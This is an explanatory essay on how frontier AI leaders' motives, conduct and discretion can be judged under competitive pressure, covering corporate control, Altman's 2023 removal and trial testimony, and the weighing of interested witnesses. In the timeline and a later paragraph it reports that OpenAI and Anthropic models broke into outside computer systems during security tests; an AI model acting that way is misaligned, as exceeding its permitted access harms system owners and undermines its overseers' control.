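# Assessing the motives and conduct of AI company leaders under competitive pressure

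## The leaders, their companies and the race between them

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. A few executives decide how fast these companies build new models and how much they test them before release. The best known are Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Elon Musk of xAI and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta. The companies compete for customers, capital, computing power and researchers. This competition puts pressure on each developer to move faster, or to spend less on safety, because its rivals might. This pressure is known as race dynamics.

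Four of the five leaders, all but Zuckerberg, have publicly warned that AI could wipe out humanity, and all four went on building it. Critics see this as hypocrisy, while admirers see a reluctant sense of duty. Choosing between such readings requires distinguishing motive, conduct and discretion. A leader's motive is what he ultimately wants from an action. His conduct is what he did, ordered, permitted or failed to prevent, whatever the motive. His discretion is the range of choices he could make without losing his job or the company, and it depends heavily on who can overrule or remove him.

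### From one nonprofit to a field of rivals

The rivalry is older than most of the companies. According to Axios' *The death of AI idealism*, Altman and Musk co-founded OpenAI largely to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly a system that can do any intellectual work a person can) before Google and Hassabis did. Hassabis, on the same account, was thinking more about curing diseases and making scientific discoveries. The main dates since then are these:

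- 2015: Altman, Musk and others found OpenAI as a nonprofit, with the mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity.
- 2019: OpenAI adds a for-profit subsidiary to pay for research on a larger scale. The nonprofit keeps control, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*.
- 2021: Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela and other former OpenAI staff start Anthropic and present it as a safer kind of AI company.
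- May 2023: Altman, Amodei and Hassabis sign a statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", as Pillay, in *The ‘Oppenheimer Moment’ That Looms Over Today’s AI Leaders*, recounts.
- October 2025: OpenAI reorganises its business after nearly a year of talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware.
- February 2026: SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, buys xAI.
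- July 2026: OpenAI and Anthropic disclose that their models broke into outside computer systems during security tests. More than 1,200 employees of frontier developers sign a petition asking Washington to create tools for slowing AI development.
- August 2026: Hassabis gives up the post of chief executive at Google DeepMind.
- September 2026: Amodei publishes an essay in favour of slowing the most powerful models, and Altman argues for something similar.
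- November 2026: Anthropic's shares begin trading on the stock market.

By December 2026, Anthropic answers to public shareholders for the first time. OpenAI may follow in 2027. *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms* (Dina, 2026) links that prospect to the arrival of two bank CEOs on the company's boards.

The leaders also disagree in public about where the danger lies. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* set out their positions from that summer. Hassabis proposed an industry-funded standards body, overseen by the federal government, to test models before release. Amodei called for mandatory safety testing and tighter controls on the chips and methods that help Chinese developers. Zuckerberg argued that wide access to powerful AI guards against a few companies and governments controlling it. Altman wanted the government to hold the tools for slowing development, so that no single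 company would make that decision. Early in 2025, while running a frontier developer of his own, Musk had put the chance of human "annihilation" by AI at 20%.

### What each leader can decide, and who can remove him

A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. A dual-class company has some shares, usually the founders', that carry more votes than the shares sold to the public.

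OpenAI is a public benefit corporation controlled by a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation. At the reorganisation, the Foundation owned 26% of the company, Microsoft about 27%, and staff and other investors the rest. The Foundation appoints the company's directors through a separate special share. Aguilar and Bracy (2026), members of a coalition critical of the company, point out in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* that the Foundation could therefore sell its whole stake and still control the board. Accounts differ on whether anyone else can remove a director. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* described the Foundation's power to appoint and remove directors as exclusive. Not For Private Gain's *November update* found that only the Foundation can appoint directors but that others can also remove them.

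OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* is its published set of rules on which dangers it tests for and what it will do when a model reaches a threshold. Under these rules, an internal Safety Advisory Group assesses the risks and recommends safeguards. Altman, as chief executive, or someone he designates then decides whether the model is safe enough to release, according to Stokel-Walker (2026) in *As Anthropic Goes Public*. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can block the release, even when the model meets the company's own thresholds. Under the California Attorney General's *MOU Between OpenAI and California AG* (2025), the company's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, on safety and security issues. If the directors keep to that rule, they cannot properly dismiss Altman for losing investors' money by holding back a dangerous model.

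It is harder to say whether the rule would survive a real conflict. Altman sits on both boards. Nine of the Foundation's eleven directors also sit on the company's board, by the count of *OpenAI Report Card*, an advocacy site that grades the company harshly. The exceptions are Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined in September 2026. Two is the minimum that regulators required, according to Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit tax law, told Stokel-Walker that with so much overlap "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". OpenAI's board has dismissed Altman once, in 2023, and he returned within four days.

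Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, but it has a trust where OpenAI has a nonprofit parent. The Long-Term Benefit Trust has places for five trustees with no financial interest in the company, and it elects and can remove four of the seven directors. The other three seats depend on a single share that the seven co-founders own jointly. That share carries 50.1% of the vote on general shareholder matters, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), so public shareholders cannot outvote it however much stock they buy. Lichtenberg (2026) explains in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that the share follows the split of the public vote if most of the co-founders cannot agree, and that it lapses after 90 days with fewer than three founders left in the group.

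Amodei therefore shares his shareholder power with six colleagues, and a board majority that he does not choose could dismiss him as chief executive. In October 2026 there was no such majority, because one of the four board seats filled by the trust was empty, leaving three directors it had chosen and three others. The pseudonymous loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, worked out from the company's filings that the chief executive broke ties under the charter in force before the share sale, unless he had a conflict of interest. A vote on Amodei's own job would presumably have been such a conflict, but a vote on a release might not have been. A risky release also might not go to the board at all. Kevin Frazier, who directs an AI law programme at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit mandate for it.

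Google DeepMind is a division of Alphabet, a listed company, and its head is an employee who reports to a superior. Since August 2026 Hassabis has been the unit's chair and Alphabet's chief scientist, concentrating on AGI strategy and scientific uses of AI. Koray Kavukcuoglu runs daily operations and reports to Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google and Alphabet (Nolan, 2026, *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*). Kavukcuoglu's responsibilities include frontier research, the Gemini app and the development of Gemini, Google's main family of models (Hürriyet Daily News, *Turkish engineer named to lead Google DeepMind*). An assessment of any Gemini release since the change should start with Kavukcuoglu and Pichai. For earlier releases, Hassabis was accountable as head of the division, with Pichai above him.

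Musk's power over xAI now comes through its owner, SpaceX, where he is chief executive, chief technical officer and chairman. According to SpaceX's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), each Class B share carries ten votes and each Class A share carries one, and Class B holders elect a majority of the board. In *Letter to SpaceX re*, Levine, DiNapoli and Frost (2026), who head three large public pension funds, put Musk's projected holding at about 79% of the votes and about 42% of the equity. Only Class B holders can remove him from his posts, and he controls their vote, so he cannot be removed without his consent.

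Zuckerberg's position at Meta is similar. Meta is a listed dual-class company, and he controls it through his super-voting stock. These shares typically carry 10 or even 20 votes each (Fortune, 2026). Defenders argue that they let founders plan for the long term, while critics argue that they make founders less accountable. Levine and colleagues consider SpaceX's terms more restrictive than Meta's because SpaceX's protect Musk's posts as well as his votes. Directors at either company can object or resign, but they cannot overrule the founder for long.

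These differences affect how much a leader can fairly be blamed for a decision. A founder who controls the vote cannot credibly claim that shareholders would have replaced him for waiting. Altman and Amodei could make that claim a little more credibly, and Hassabis, who answered to Pichai, more credibly still. But even a leader whom nobody can dismiss may lose researchers, customers and lenders, and the pressure to keep racing comes from those losses.

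### Four more weeks of testing

Suppose a developer has a new model ready to sell, but its testers ask for four more weeks to check how well the safeguards hold. Early results suggest the model could help people break into computer systems. The law allows the developer to release the model now or wait.

If the leader agrees, most of the people who benefit are outside the company. Users face less risk, as do strangers whose systems an attacker might have broken into with the model's help. They will probably never know they benefited, because they cannot see an attack that didn't happen. The losses fall immediately on the company. It gives up a month of sales, and customers who choose a supplier that month may sign with a rival and stay there. It may also lose researchers who want to work on the best model, if a rival has it.

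The leader also has to guess what rivals will do. If they wait too, nobody loses much by the month's delay. If they don't, the public may face nearly the same danger from a rival's model, while the careful company ends up with less money and influence. Every leader can reason this way about the others, so they all release early, even though each would have preferred that everyone wait. Researchers have built formal models of this problem.

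Helen Toner, a policy researcher who sat on OpenAI's board until 2023, told Pillay of "multiple instances" in which AI teams had to cut corners and skip steps to beat a competitor to launch day. She names no companies in her quoted remarks, so they are better evidence that this happens than of how often. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* reported that, under its risk framework, OpenAI may adjust its safety requirements, on certain conditions, if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable protections. This policy can be defended, since one company's caution achieves less once the dangerous capability is available elsewhere, but it could also spread one developer's haste to the others.

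The same logic applies to customers. Anthropic wanted to restrict the Pentagon's use of its models, including for mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon blacklisted the company, and rivals accepted the "all lawful use" terms that Anthropic had rejected, according to Axios. Anthropic was penalized for its caution, and the Pentagon got roughly what it wanted from other companies.

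Events at Google in the summer of 2026 are weaker evidence. Gemini 3.5 Pro was months behind its original June target, and two of Google's best-known researchers, Noam Shazeer and John Jumper, left for OpenAI and Anthropic. Nolan does not attribute the delay to safety testing, and the departures may have contributed to the delay rather than resulted from it. A remark by Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, is more telling. Dean, who left at the same time to co-found a company, told the *New York Times* that working outside a public company leaves room for decisions that aren't purely in the company's financial interest.

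Whether the testers get their four weeks also depends on how much standing they have. In 2026, ahead of an expected share sale, OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic risks from its models. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* reports that the company described this as streamlining. Jan Leike, who once led a safety team there, accused the company of neglecting safety for "shiny products". He knew the company from the inside, but he had quit in 2024 and moved to Anthropic, a direct competitor.

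Delay can hurt outsiders too. If the model would speed up medical research, patients wait longer for the results, and people who defend computer systems wait longer for a tool that might help them. Amodei has described nearly every decision he makes as "balanced on the edge of a knife". He thinks that building too fast could lead humanity to lose control of AI, and that building too slowly could let authoritarian countries win. A leader who refuses the four-week delay may give these reasons sincerely, but a leader who simply wanted the sales would give them too.

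### Four questions about one decision

Suppose the leader does refuse, and a criminal later uses the model to break into a hospital's network. The public is then likely to argue about four questions as if they were one, although answering one seldom settles another. The questions are what the leader wanted, whether the decision was reasonable given what he knew, whether his conduct was honest and lawful, and whether he is fit to hold the power he has.

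Motives are usually mixed. OpenAI's founders announced a mission to benefit humanity and also wanted to build AGI before Hassabis did. Outsiders can easily misjudge motives. Constantin (2026), in *Google moved its AI power to California. Kavukcuoglu now holds it*, gives two competing explanations for why Hassabis stepped back. The company presented the change as a move towards strategy and science. A model's delay and staff departures suggest a less comfortable explanation, but they don't establish it.

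Whether a decision was reasonable depends on the information available at the time, so the hospital attack cannot by itself show that this one was unreasonable. Before July 2026, a leader might have thought it unlikely that a model would break into outside systems during a test. After the disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic, no head of a frontier developer could treat that as far-fetched, so a refusal that was defensible in June could be careless in August. The leader's motives, whether greedy or well-meaning, do not determine whether the decision was reasonable.

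Public records provide evidence about leaders' honesty and lawfulness, but some of it is stronger than the rest. In March 2026 a jury found Musk liable for defrauding Twitter's shareholders, a verdict he is trying to overturn. In May his trust reached a proposed settlement with the US securities regulator over late disclosure of his Twitter stake, without admitting or denying wrongdoing. Levine and colleagues list both cases. *OpenAI Report Card* alleges self-dealing by Altman and says a House committee is investigating him, but an open investigation does not establish wrongdoing. Courts also rule only on the legal questions before them. In Musk's suit against OpenAI, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers cut off his testimony about human extinction as outside the scope of the case. She had told the lawyers she suspected that a number of people would not want to put humanity's future in Musk's hands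 either. The trial could test whether OpenAI's change of structure had betrayed its original mission, but not who ought to be building AGI.

Assessing a leader's fitness requires looking ahead and considering more than character. Bebchuk and Kastiel (2026) argue in *Even Musk Admirers Should Be Troubled by SpaceX’s Governance* that an investor who thinks Musk is the most capable person to run the company must still ask how he would divide the gains, whether his interests would stay aligned with other shareholders' if he sold most of his stake, how much attention he would give the job, and whether he would still suit it at 74 if he suits it at 54. Those questions apply to all five leaders. Hassabis has said that the people leading this technology carry "probably too much" responsibility. If he is right, replacing one of them with a better person would only partly solve the problem.

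Which of these questions matters most depends on who is asking. An employee who thinks her company is doing harm can leave or stay and argue. The economist Albert Hirschman called this choice exit or voice, and Umoh's *AI leaders are warning the race is dangerous* applies it to recent resignations. The employee has to judge the leader's motives, because staying makes sense only if he will give something up for safety when she brings him bad news.

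Investors need to know whether a leader is fit, in Bebchuk and Kastiel's narrower sense, and whether he is honest, because they rely on what the company discloses. They can't always sell their shares if they have doubts. Levine and colleagues wrote to SpaceX partly because their funds track the broad market and would end up holding its shares once the main indices included it.

Regulators need to know above all whether a company told the truth and obeyed the law. Motive matters mainly where an offence requires intent. In October 2026 the Federal Trade Commission demanded documents from OpenAI and Anthropic about their safety incidents and safeguards, as part of a consumer protection investigation. Regulators have more to enforce than they did in early 2025, when Pillay wrote that none of the developers' safety policies were backed by the force of law. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published an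 account of how its practices line up with California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

A journalist is best placed to find out what the leader knew and when, which bears on whether the decision was reasonable and whether the public account of it was honest. Documents and witnesses can establish what he knew and when, but they rarely establish his motives. A confident story about a living person's motives can do him an injustice that a later correction won't undo.

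Voters cannot dismiss any of these men, but they can elect legislators who decide what powers the head of a frontier developer should have. Voters should therefore consider whether each man is fit to hold those powers, and whether the powers would still be acceptable if his successor were less able or less honest.

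## Gathering the record and weighing the witnesses

Outsiders must rely on other people's evidence to answer these questions, and most of those people gained or lost something by what the leader did. A source deserves more trust if its author saw the events, described them soon afterwards and could be penalized for a false statement. On those grounds, sworn testimony and court exhibits rank first, then securities filings, documents written at the time, named interviews, leaks and, last, the leader's own essays. This ranking is only a starting point, because a text message sent during an event is often more reliable than sworn testimony about it three years later.

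### What each kind of source is worth

Witnesses under oath risk prosecution for perjury if they lie, and the opposing lawyer can question them. But lawyers choose the questions, and the public often sees only some of the answers. According to Sources' *20 revelations from Elon Musk's lawsuit*, the depositions made public before the trial of Musk's suit against OpenAI were partial. News reports can also distort testimony. RTÉ reported that Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's co-founder and former chief scientist, testified to spending about a year gathering evidence against Altman. 97.9 WEVE reported that he had been thinking about removing Altman for at least a year, and that he prepared the evidence at the board's request. The second version matches his earlier deposition and sounds much less like a year-long campaign. The best check is to read the transcript, including the cross-examination.

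Court exhibits have the added advantage that the other side can challenge them, but each side still picks the pages that help it. At Sutskever's deposition, OpenAI's lawyer objected that Musk's team had highlighted passages in the copies it handed him. Readers can check for selective evidence by reading the whole thread and the documents the other side produced from the same weeks.

A company that sells shares to the public can owe investors damages for false statements in its filings, and so can the executives who sign them. Filings are therefore good evidence on ownership and voting power, but not on what a leader fears, because lawyers list every risk they can think of to protect against lawsuits. A useful check is to compare a filing's warnings with what the company told customers in the same month. OpenAI was private when its board removed Altman in 2023, so no prospectus describes the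 removal.

Documents written at the time are free of hindsight, but people write emails to persuade someone, and they may know little about their subject. A reader can test a claim in such a document by asking how the writer knew it. Two days after Altman's removal, Microsoft's technology chief, Kevin Scott, told colleagues that Sutskever had been "increasingly at odds with his boss". Internal Tech Emails' *The fate of civilization is at stake* (2026) reproduces the start of his message. Scott did not sit on OpenAI's board and offered only Microsoft's "best understanding".

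Older documents can also help settle disputes about later testimony. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former technology chief, testified by video about someone "creating chaos" among executives. Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* took her to mean Musk, while Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026) took her to mean Altman. It is much more likely that she meant Altman, because in September 2022 she wrote in a list of complaints about his management that constant panic "generates chaos and churn".

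People who give interviews under their own names usually risk only their reputations, and the interviewer may be friendly. One check is whether they later say the same thing under oath. Robertson and Lopatto (2026), in *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*, noted that Helen Toner's trial testimony repeated parts of a podcast she had recorded in 2024. She therefore didn't invent those parts for the trial, though she could have been mistaken both times.

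Leaks can reveal what a company wouldn't publish, but the leaker decides what to leave out. Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, who investigated Altman for the *New Yorker*, kept hearing lurid claims about his private life, which people in the industry treated as common knowledge. In WNYC Studios' *Sam Altman’s Trust Issues at OpenAI*, Farrow said months of checking had turned up no evidence for the most persistent one. He also said that rivals were pushing such claims and that some dossiers came from intermediaries whom Musk paid. Musk declined an interview, but intermediaries of his responded during fact-checking. Anyone using a leak should ask who gains from it and look for a second source that doesn't depend on the first.

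A leader's essays show what he wanted readers to believe when he published them. Marantz pointed out that Altman warned in blog posts a few years ago that a misaligned AI might wipe out humanity, but promises cures for cancer in recent ones. Altman may have changed his mind or just his pitch. Where a court has released private messages from the same dates, they are the best check.

### The removal and return of Sam Altman

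On November 16, 2023, OpenAI directors Sutskever, Toner, Adam D'Angelo and the technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley signed a document dismissing Altman as chief executive and naming Murati as his interim replacement. The board announced the decision the next day, saying that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", but gave no examples. Within days, Altman was chief executive again and most of the directors who had removed him had left the board. Field (2026), in *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster*, reconstructs that weekend from the trial exhibits.

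Much of the board's evidence came in a 52-page memo by Sutskever. On the first page, he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting his executives against one another. Musk's and OpenAI's lawyers both questioned Sutskever about the memo under oath in October 2025, and the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript* records much of the exchange. He said the independent directors had asked him for supporting screenshots. He sent them the memo as a disappearing email because he feared a leak. He kept it from Altman because he thought that if Altman knew about the directors' discussions, he "would just find a way to make them disappear". Sutskever had wanted Altman out for at least a year, but had waited until most of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam".

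The secrecy may have been necessary, but it left Altman no chance to correct mistakes before the vote. Sutskever had also done little checking. When OpenAI's lawyer asked why he hadn't spoken to the people his memo named, he answered, "It didn't occur to me." Most or all of his screenshots came from Murati, and so did the memo's account of why Altman had left the start-up incubator Y Combinator. She had gotten that account from another executive, and Sutskever never asked that executive about it.

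The most serious allegation about safety has the same weakness. OpenAI had an internal deployment safety board that reviewed new models before release. In *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words*, Peters (2026) reported Murati's sworn testimony that Altman had falsely told her the legal department had excused a new model from this review. Sutskever's memo included what appears to be the same episode, involving GPT-4 Turbo. But he had not spoken to Jason Kwon, the executive whose legal opinion was in question, and he admitted that he didn't know whether the model had gone through the review or whether Altman had opposed one.

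When asked, Sutskever said he had not since learned facts that changed his view, but had learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge for matters like this". Some of his complaints were first-hand, such as his claim that Altman had told him and a colleague conflicting things about how the company would be run. The memo is therefore good evidence of what two senior executives believed, but weaker evidence of events that neither Sutskever nor the directors looked into.

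Amodei had kept notes too. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman's trustworthiness* (2026) reports that the magazine found that memos by OpenAI staff, including Sutskever and Amodei, amounted to "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations". Amodei was not yet a competitor at the time, but he was already in a struggle over who would run OpenAI. Sutskever testified that Amodei had wanted to run all of the company's research and have Greg Brockman, another co-founder, fired. Sutskever thought those conditions were unfair and faulted Altman for not rejecting them outright.

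Amodei may also have had a stake in the outcome of the firing. Sutskever recalled that on the weekend after it, the directors discussed a merger in which Anthropic would have taken over OpenAI's leadership. Amodei and his sister joined a call about it. Sutskever did not know which side had approached the other, and he remembered Toner as the director most in favour. The talks ended almost at once over practical obstacles that Anthropic raised. This account rests on Sutskever's memory of a confused weekend, and talks held after the firing don't show that the directors fired Altman to bring about a merger.

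More than 750 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned. The letter showed that they wanted Altman back and objected to how the board had acted, but it could not show that the board's accusations were false, because few of the signatories could have seen the evidence. Murati, who had supplied much of that evidence, signed first. Sutskever also signed, and later explained that he was trying to save the company from destruction, according to *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026).

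Murati's position is the hardest to interpret. She testified that Altman had at times deceived her, but that she had wanted him to stay as chief executive and had pressed the directors for a fuller justification. Yet she texted Altman that weekend that the board had "walked me through all the reasons". The two accounts are consistent if the reasons did not persuade her. Toner testified that Murati's concerns had contributed materially to the decision to remove him. She said Murati had been waiting to see which way the wind blew and "didn't realize that she was the wind", and that Murati "seemed totally uninterested in telling her team" about her part in the decision.

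### The law firm's unpublished reasoning

After Altman returned, a special committee of the new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. According to OpenAI, the firm held dozens of interviews and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. In March 2024 the company published a summary but kept the report private. According to the summary, the old board had acted within its "broad discretion", but Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". The summary also criticised the directors for acting without hearing Altman's side and for failing to see that firing him would destabilise the company (Fortune, *Sam Altman confirms return to OpenAI board*, 2024). Sutskever later agreed that the process was rushed and blamed the board's inexperience.

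WilmerHale found that the board did not have to fire Altman, which is weaker than the acquittal suggested by the headline of Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI’s Altman Returns to Board After Probe Clears Him* (2024). Altman's critics can also read too much into the firm's findings. It found that the old board's announcement had accurately described its decision and its reasons, which is different from finding that Altman had misled anyone.

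The summary also said that the firing did not arise from concerns about product safety. That seems to conflict with Murati's testimony and with TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*, which reported that the release of GPT-4 in India was one of the board's red flags. The accounts may be compatible, because directors can lose faith in an executive who misdescribes a safety procedure even if they don't think the product itself is dangerous. The full report might show whether WilmerHale looked into the safety-board episode and what Kwon told the firm.

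The directors who commissioned the review owed their seats to the settlement that brought Altman back, which also raises a question about their independence. Altman testified that he had agreed to return only if the old board left and a new one came in that "would work with me", according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). Sutskever said he had no reason to doubt the independence of the two directors he was asked about, Bret Taylor and Larry Summers. Publishing the review's reasoning would have let other people judge for themselves.

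### What later witnesses and reporters added

The trial in April and May 2026 put the former directors' reasons on the record. Toner described "a pattern of behavior" involving Altman's honesty and resistance to oversight, with no single decisive act. She testified that she had learned of ChatGPT's release from screenshots on Twitter. McCauley spoke of "buckets of concerns" and said the directors had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us". *OpenAI CEO Altman Fueled 'Toxic Culture Of Lying,' Jury Told* (Atkins, 2026) reports that McCauley thought Altman's behaviour had spread to others in the company.

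Altman rejected this portrayal. Asked whether he was completely trustworthy, he paused and said, "I think so." He would not concede that the board had fired him for lying, and blamed miscommunication and a breakdown in trust. ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* quoted him saying, "I was not trying to deceive the board."

Musk's side also called David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, as an expert on how nonprofits should be run. He estimated that he had earned between $300,000 and $375,000 from the case. Schizer said that a board could not accept a chief executive who released a model without a safety review and falsely said that none was needed. But Musk's lawyer had told him to assume that this had happened, and Schizer had no evidence of his own about it. His testimony therefore helps only with the standard for judging Altman's conduct.

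The *New Yorker* investigation, published just before the trial, drew on interviews with more than a hundred people and over a dozen conversations with Altman. Farrow and Marantz found no "smoking gun" but described a long accumulation of incidents, some of them trivial. Colleagues recalled Altman saying he was a champion table tennis player, then turning out to be one of the worst in the office. Altman said he was probably joking. The reporters also described a plan to have China, Russia and the United States bid against one another for OpenAI's future technology, which alarmed some employees enough that they threatened to quit. OpenAI never carried out the plan, and replied that it was one of many ideas the company had considered.

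Farrow, who spent many hours with Altman, came away thinking that Altman often believes what he says in the moment and genuinely dislikes conflict. This impression is informed, but it is still an inference about motive and weaker evidence than the incidents themselves.

### What the trial showed about Musk

Musk presented himself to the jury as the defender of OpenAI's original safety mission. Altman testified that Musk had wanted to profit from the company and control it, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026). The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026) catalogues emails from the early years, which give some support to each man's account.

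Musk drafted most of OpenAI's founding mission, and in 2015 he called AI potentially "the biggest near-term existential threat". In September 2017 he told Brockman and Sutskever to go off on their own or "continue with OpenAI as a nonprofit". But before OpenAI was founded, he had suggested an ordinary company with a parallel nonprofit. In December 2016, worried about DeepMind's progress, he told associates that the nonprofit structure "might, in hindsight, have been the wrong move".

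Control mattered a great deal to Musk. A draft ownership table from 2017 gave him 51.2% of a proposed for-profit company and his three co-founders about 11% each. Brockman and Sutskever had proposed those figures, so the table alone doesn't prove that he demanded a majority. His own emails are clearer evidence. Sutskever offered him three board seats, but Musk asked for the right to appoint four directors. He wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control", though he said this would change quickly as the board grew. Brockman and Sutskever feared that he would keep "unilateral absolute control over the AGI".

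Altman also testified that when the founders asked what would happen to this control if Musk died, Musk suggested that it might pass to his children. The evidence for that remark is Altman's memory, and Musk was suing him. Sutskever testified that Musk's push for a controlling stake "felt aggressive," which supports the account that Musk pushed hard for control but not the remark about his children.

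Musk asked for any damages to go to OpenAI's charitable arm. He also asked the court to remove Altman and Brockman and undo the company's conversion, which would have hurt a direct competitor of xAI. In a February 2025 text in the trial record, he asked whether Zuckerberg would join a bid for OpenAI's intellectual property. These interests are good reasons to distrust Musk's account of his own motives, but they have no bearing on whether Murati told the truth.

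### The main allegations against Altman

In this table, "documented" means that a paper from the time establishes what the first column describes. The other labels describe the evidence and are not verdicts. The jury settled none of these disputes because it found that Musk had sued too late.

| Allegation | Standing | Basis | Reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| In 2017 Brockman and Sutskever told Altman they could not fully trust his judgement, and questioned his motives | Documented | Their email, listed by The Verge | Altman wrote back that he remained enthusiastic about the nonprofit structure |
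| In 2022 Murati complained that he caused chaos and undermined the company's leadership | Documented | Her written list, quoted by Field | Altman told the *New Yorker* reporters that he had been a people pleaser and had changed over time |
| He falsely told Murati that a model could skip the safety board | Sworn but disputed | Murati's testimony | Altman said he disagreed with the witnesses who called him deceptive |
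| He failed to tell the board about ChatGPT's release | Sworn but disputed | Toner's testimony, and that of another former director, Shivon Zilis | Altman spoke generally of "misunderstandings" and denied trying to deceive the board |
| He showed a pattern of dishonesty and resisted oversight | Sworn but disputed | Sutskever, Toner and McCauley | "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson" |
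| Company leaders considered a bidding contest between governments for AGI | Reported by unnamed sources | Insiders' accounts, described in WNYC Studios' interview | OpenAI said it was one of many ideas and went no further |
| He concealed financial conflicts, including an indirect interest in OpenAI | Denied | Questions from Musk's lawyer, which are not evidence in themselves | Altman said he had fully disclosed his conflicts and stepped aside where appropriate |
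| He and Brockman "stole a charity" | Denied | Musk's lawsuit | Altman said the founders never promised Musk to avoid a for-profit arm, and that the nonprofit is now among the richest charities |

### Witnesses with something to gain

Many of Altman's accusers now compete with him. Sutskever founded Safe Superintelligence, Murati co-founded Thinking Machines Lab, and Amodei and Musk run their own frontier AI companies. Toner and McCauley lost their board seats and have a controversial decision to defend, their vote to remove him. Zilis works for Musk's company Neuralink and is the mother of four of Musk's children.

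People who were happy working for Altman had less reason to contact a reporter, and Musk's lawyers had little reason to call them as witnesses. Farrow said most of his sources felt they couldn't rely on what Altman told them, but these were people who agreed to talk, and their views may be very different from those of most people who have worked with Altman. Altman's defenders have interests too. According to Axios, Brockman acknowledged at the trial that his stake in OpenAI was worth more than $20 billion, and perhaps closer to $30 billion.

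A witness's interests should affect how much an accusation counts, which depends on how much more likely the witness would be to make it if it were true than if it were false. Suppose a bitter rival would make it 90% of the time if it were true and 60% of the time if it were false. The ratio is 1.5, so someone who began with even odds should now think the accusation 60% likely to be true. Now suppose an employee with shares and a career to lose would make it 20% of the time if it were true and 2% of the time if it were false. The ratio is 10, which raises even odds to about 91%. These figures are invented, but they show that a rival's accusation is still some evidence. They also show why silence is often very weak evidence against an accusation, since the employee would usually stay silent even if it were true.

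Dates help to estimate that ratio. Murati wrote down her complaints in 2022, while she worked for Altman, and apparently gave them to him directly. Her later start-up cannot explain those complaints, but it might have affected how she described him in her deposition, so the older document deserves more weight wherever the two differ. Brockman's doubts about Altman in 2017 are similarly valuable because he has since become one of Altman's closest allies.

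Statements that go against a witness's interests or side also deserve extra weight. Sutskever had reasons both to damage OpenAI and to protect it. He competes with the company, but when he testified he still owned a stake in it and thought it was probably paying his lawyers. Rosie Campbell, a former safety employee, criticised OpenAI for losing its focus on research and closing her team. Under questioning by OpenAI's lawyers, she conceded that, in her "speculative opinion", its approach to safety was better than xAI's. Because Musk's lawyers had called her as a witness, her concession deserves more weight than the same opinion from an OpenAI executive.

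Several witnesses may be repeating a single source. The claim about the safety board appears in Sutskever's memo, Murati's testimony and the facts that Schizer assumed, but it should count as one witness's account, because the first two trace back to Murati and Schizer's assumption adds no evidence. The evidence about ChatGPT is broader. Zilis, who has close ties to Musk, testified that the board "voiced extreme concern" about the lack of communication before the release, but the evidence also comes from Toner, who served on the same board and had no such ties.

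It also helps to separate what a witness observed from how they described it. Sutskever called it lying when Altman told two people conflicting things about how the company would run, but Altman might call it avoiding an argument. An investigator can establish that Altman made the conflicting statements without deciding which description is right, and a director could reasonably object to the statements either way.

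Colleagues who are content with Altman can help if investigators ask them about particular events instead of his character. For example, Kwon could say whether he told Altman that GPT-4 Turbo didn't need a safety review, and OpenAI's records should show whether the model had one.

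## Estimating how much competition explains

Even a complete record of what a leader did would not settle why he did it. Competition explains a decision to the extent that the leader would have decided differently without rivals, and character explains it to the extent that another person in the same post would have decided differently. Both can explain the same decision, as when a chief executive cuts a safety test short only because a rival is close behind, but a more cautious person in his position would have let the test finish.

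Researchers cannot observe how OpenAI would have behaved without Google as a competitor, so they have modelled races mathematically, paid volunteers to compete in experiments, and studied what happened to companies when their executives moved to other firms or died.

### A race between equal teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, drawn at random between zero and a maximum, µ. Each then chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

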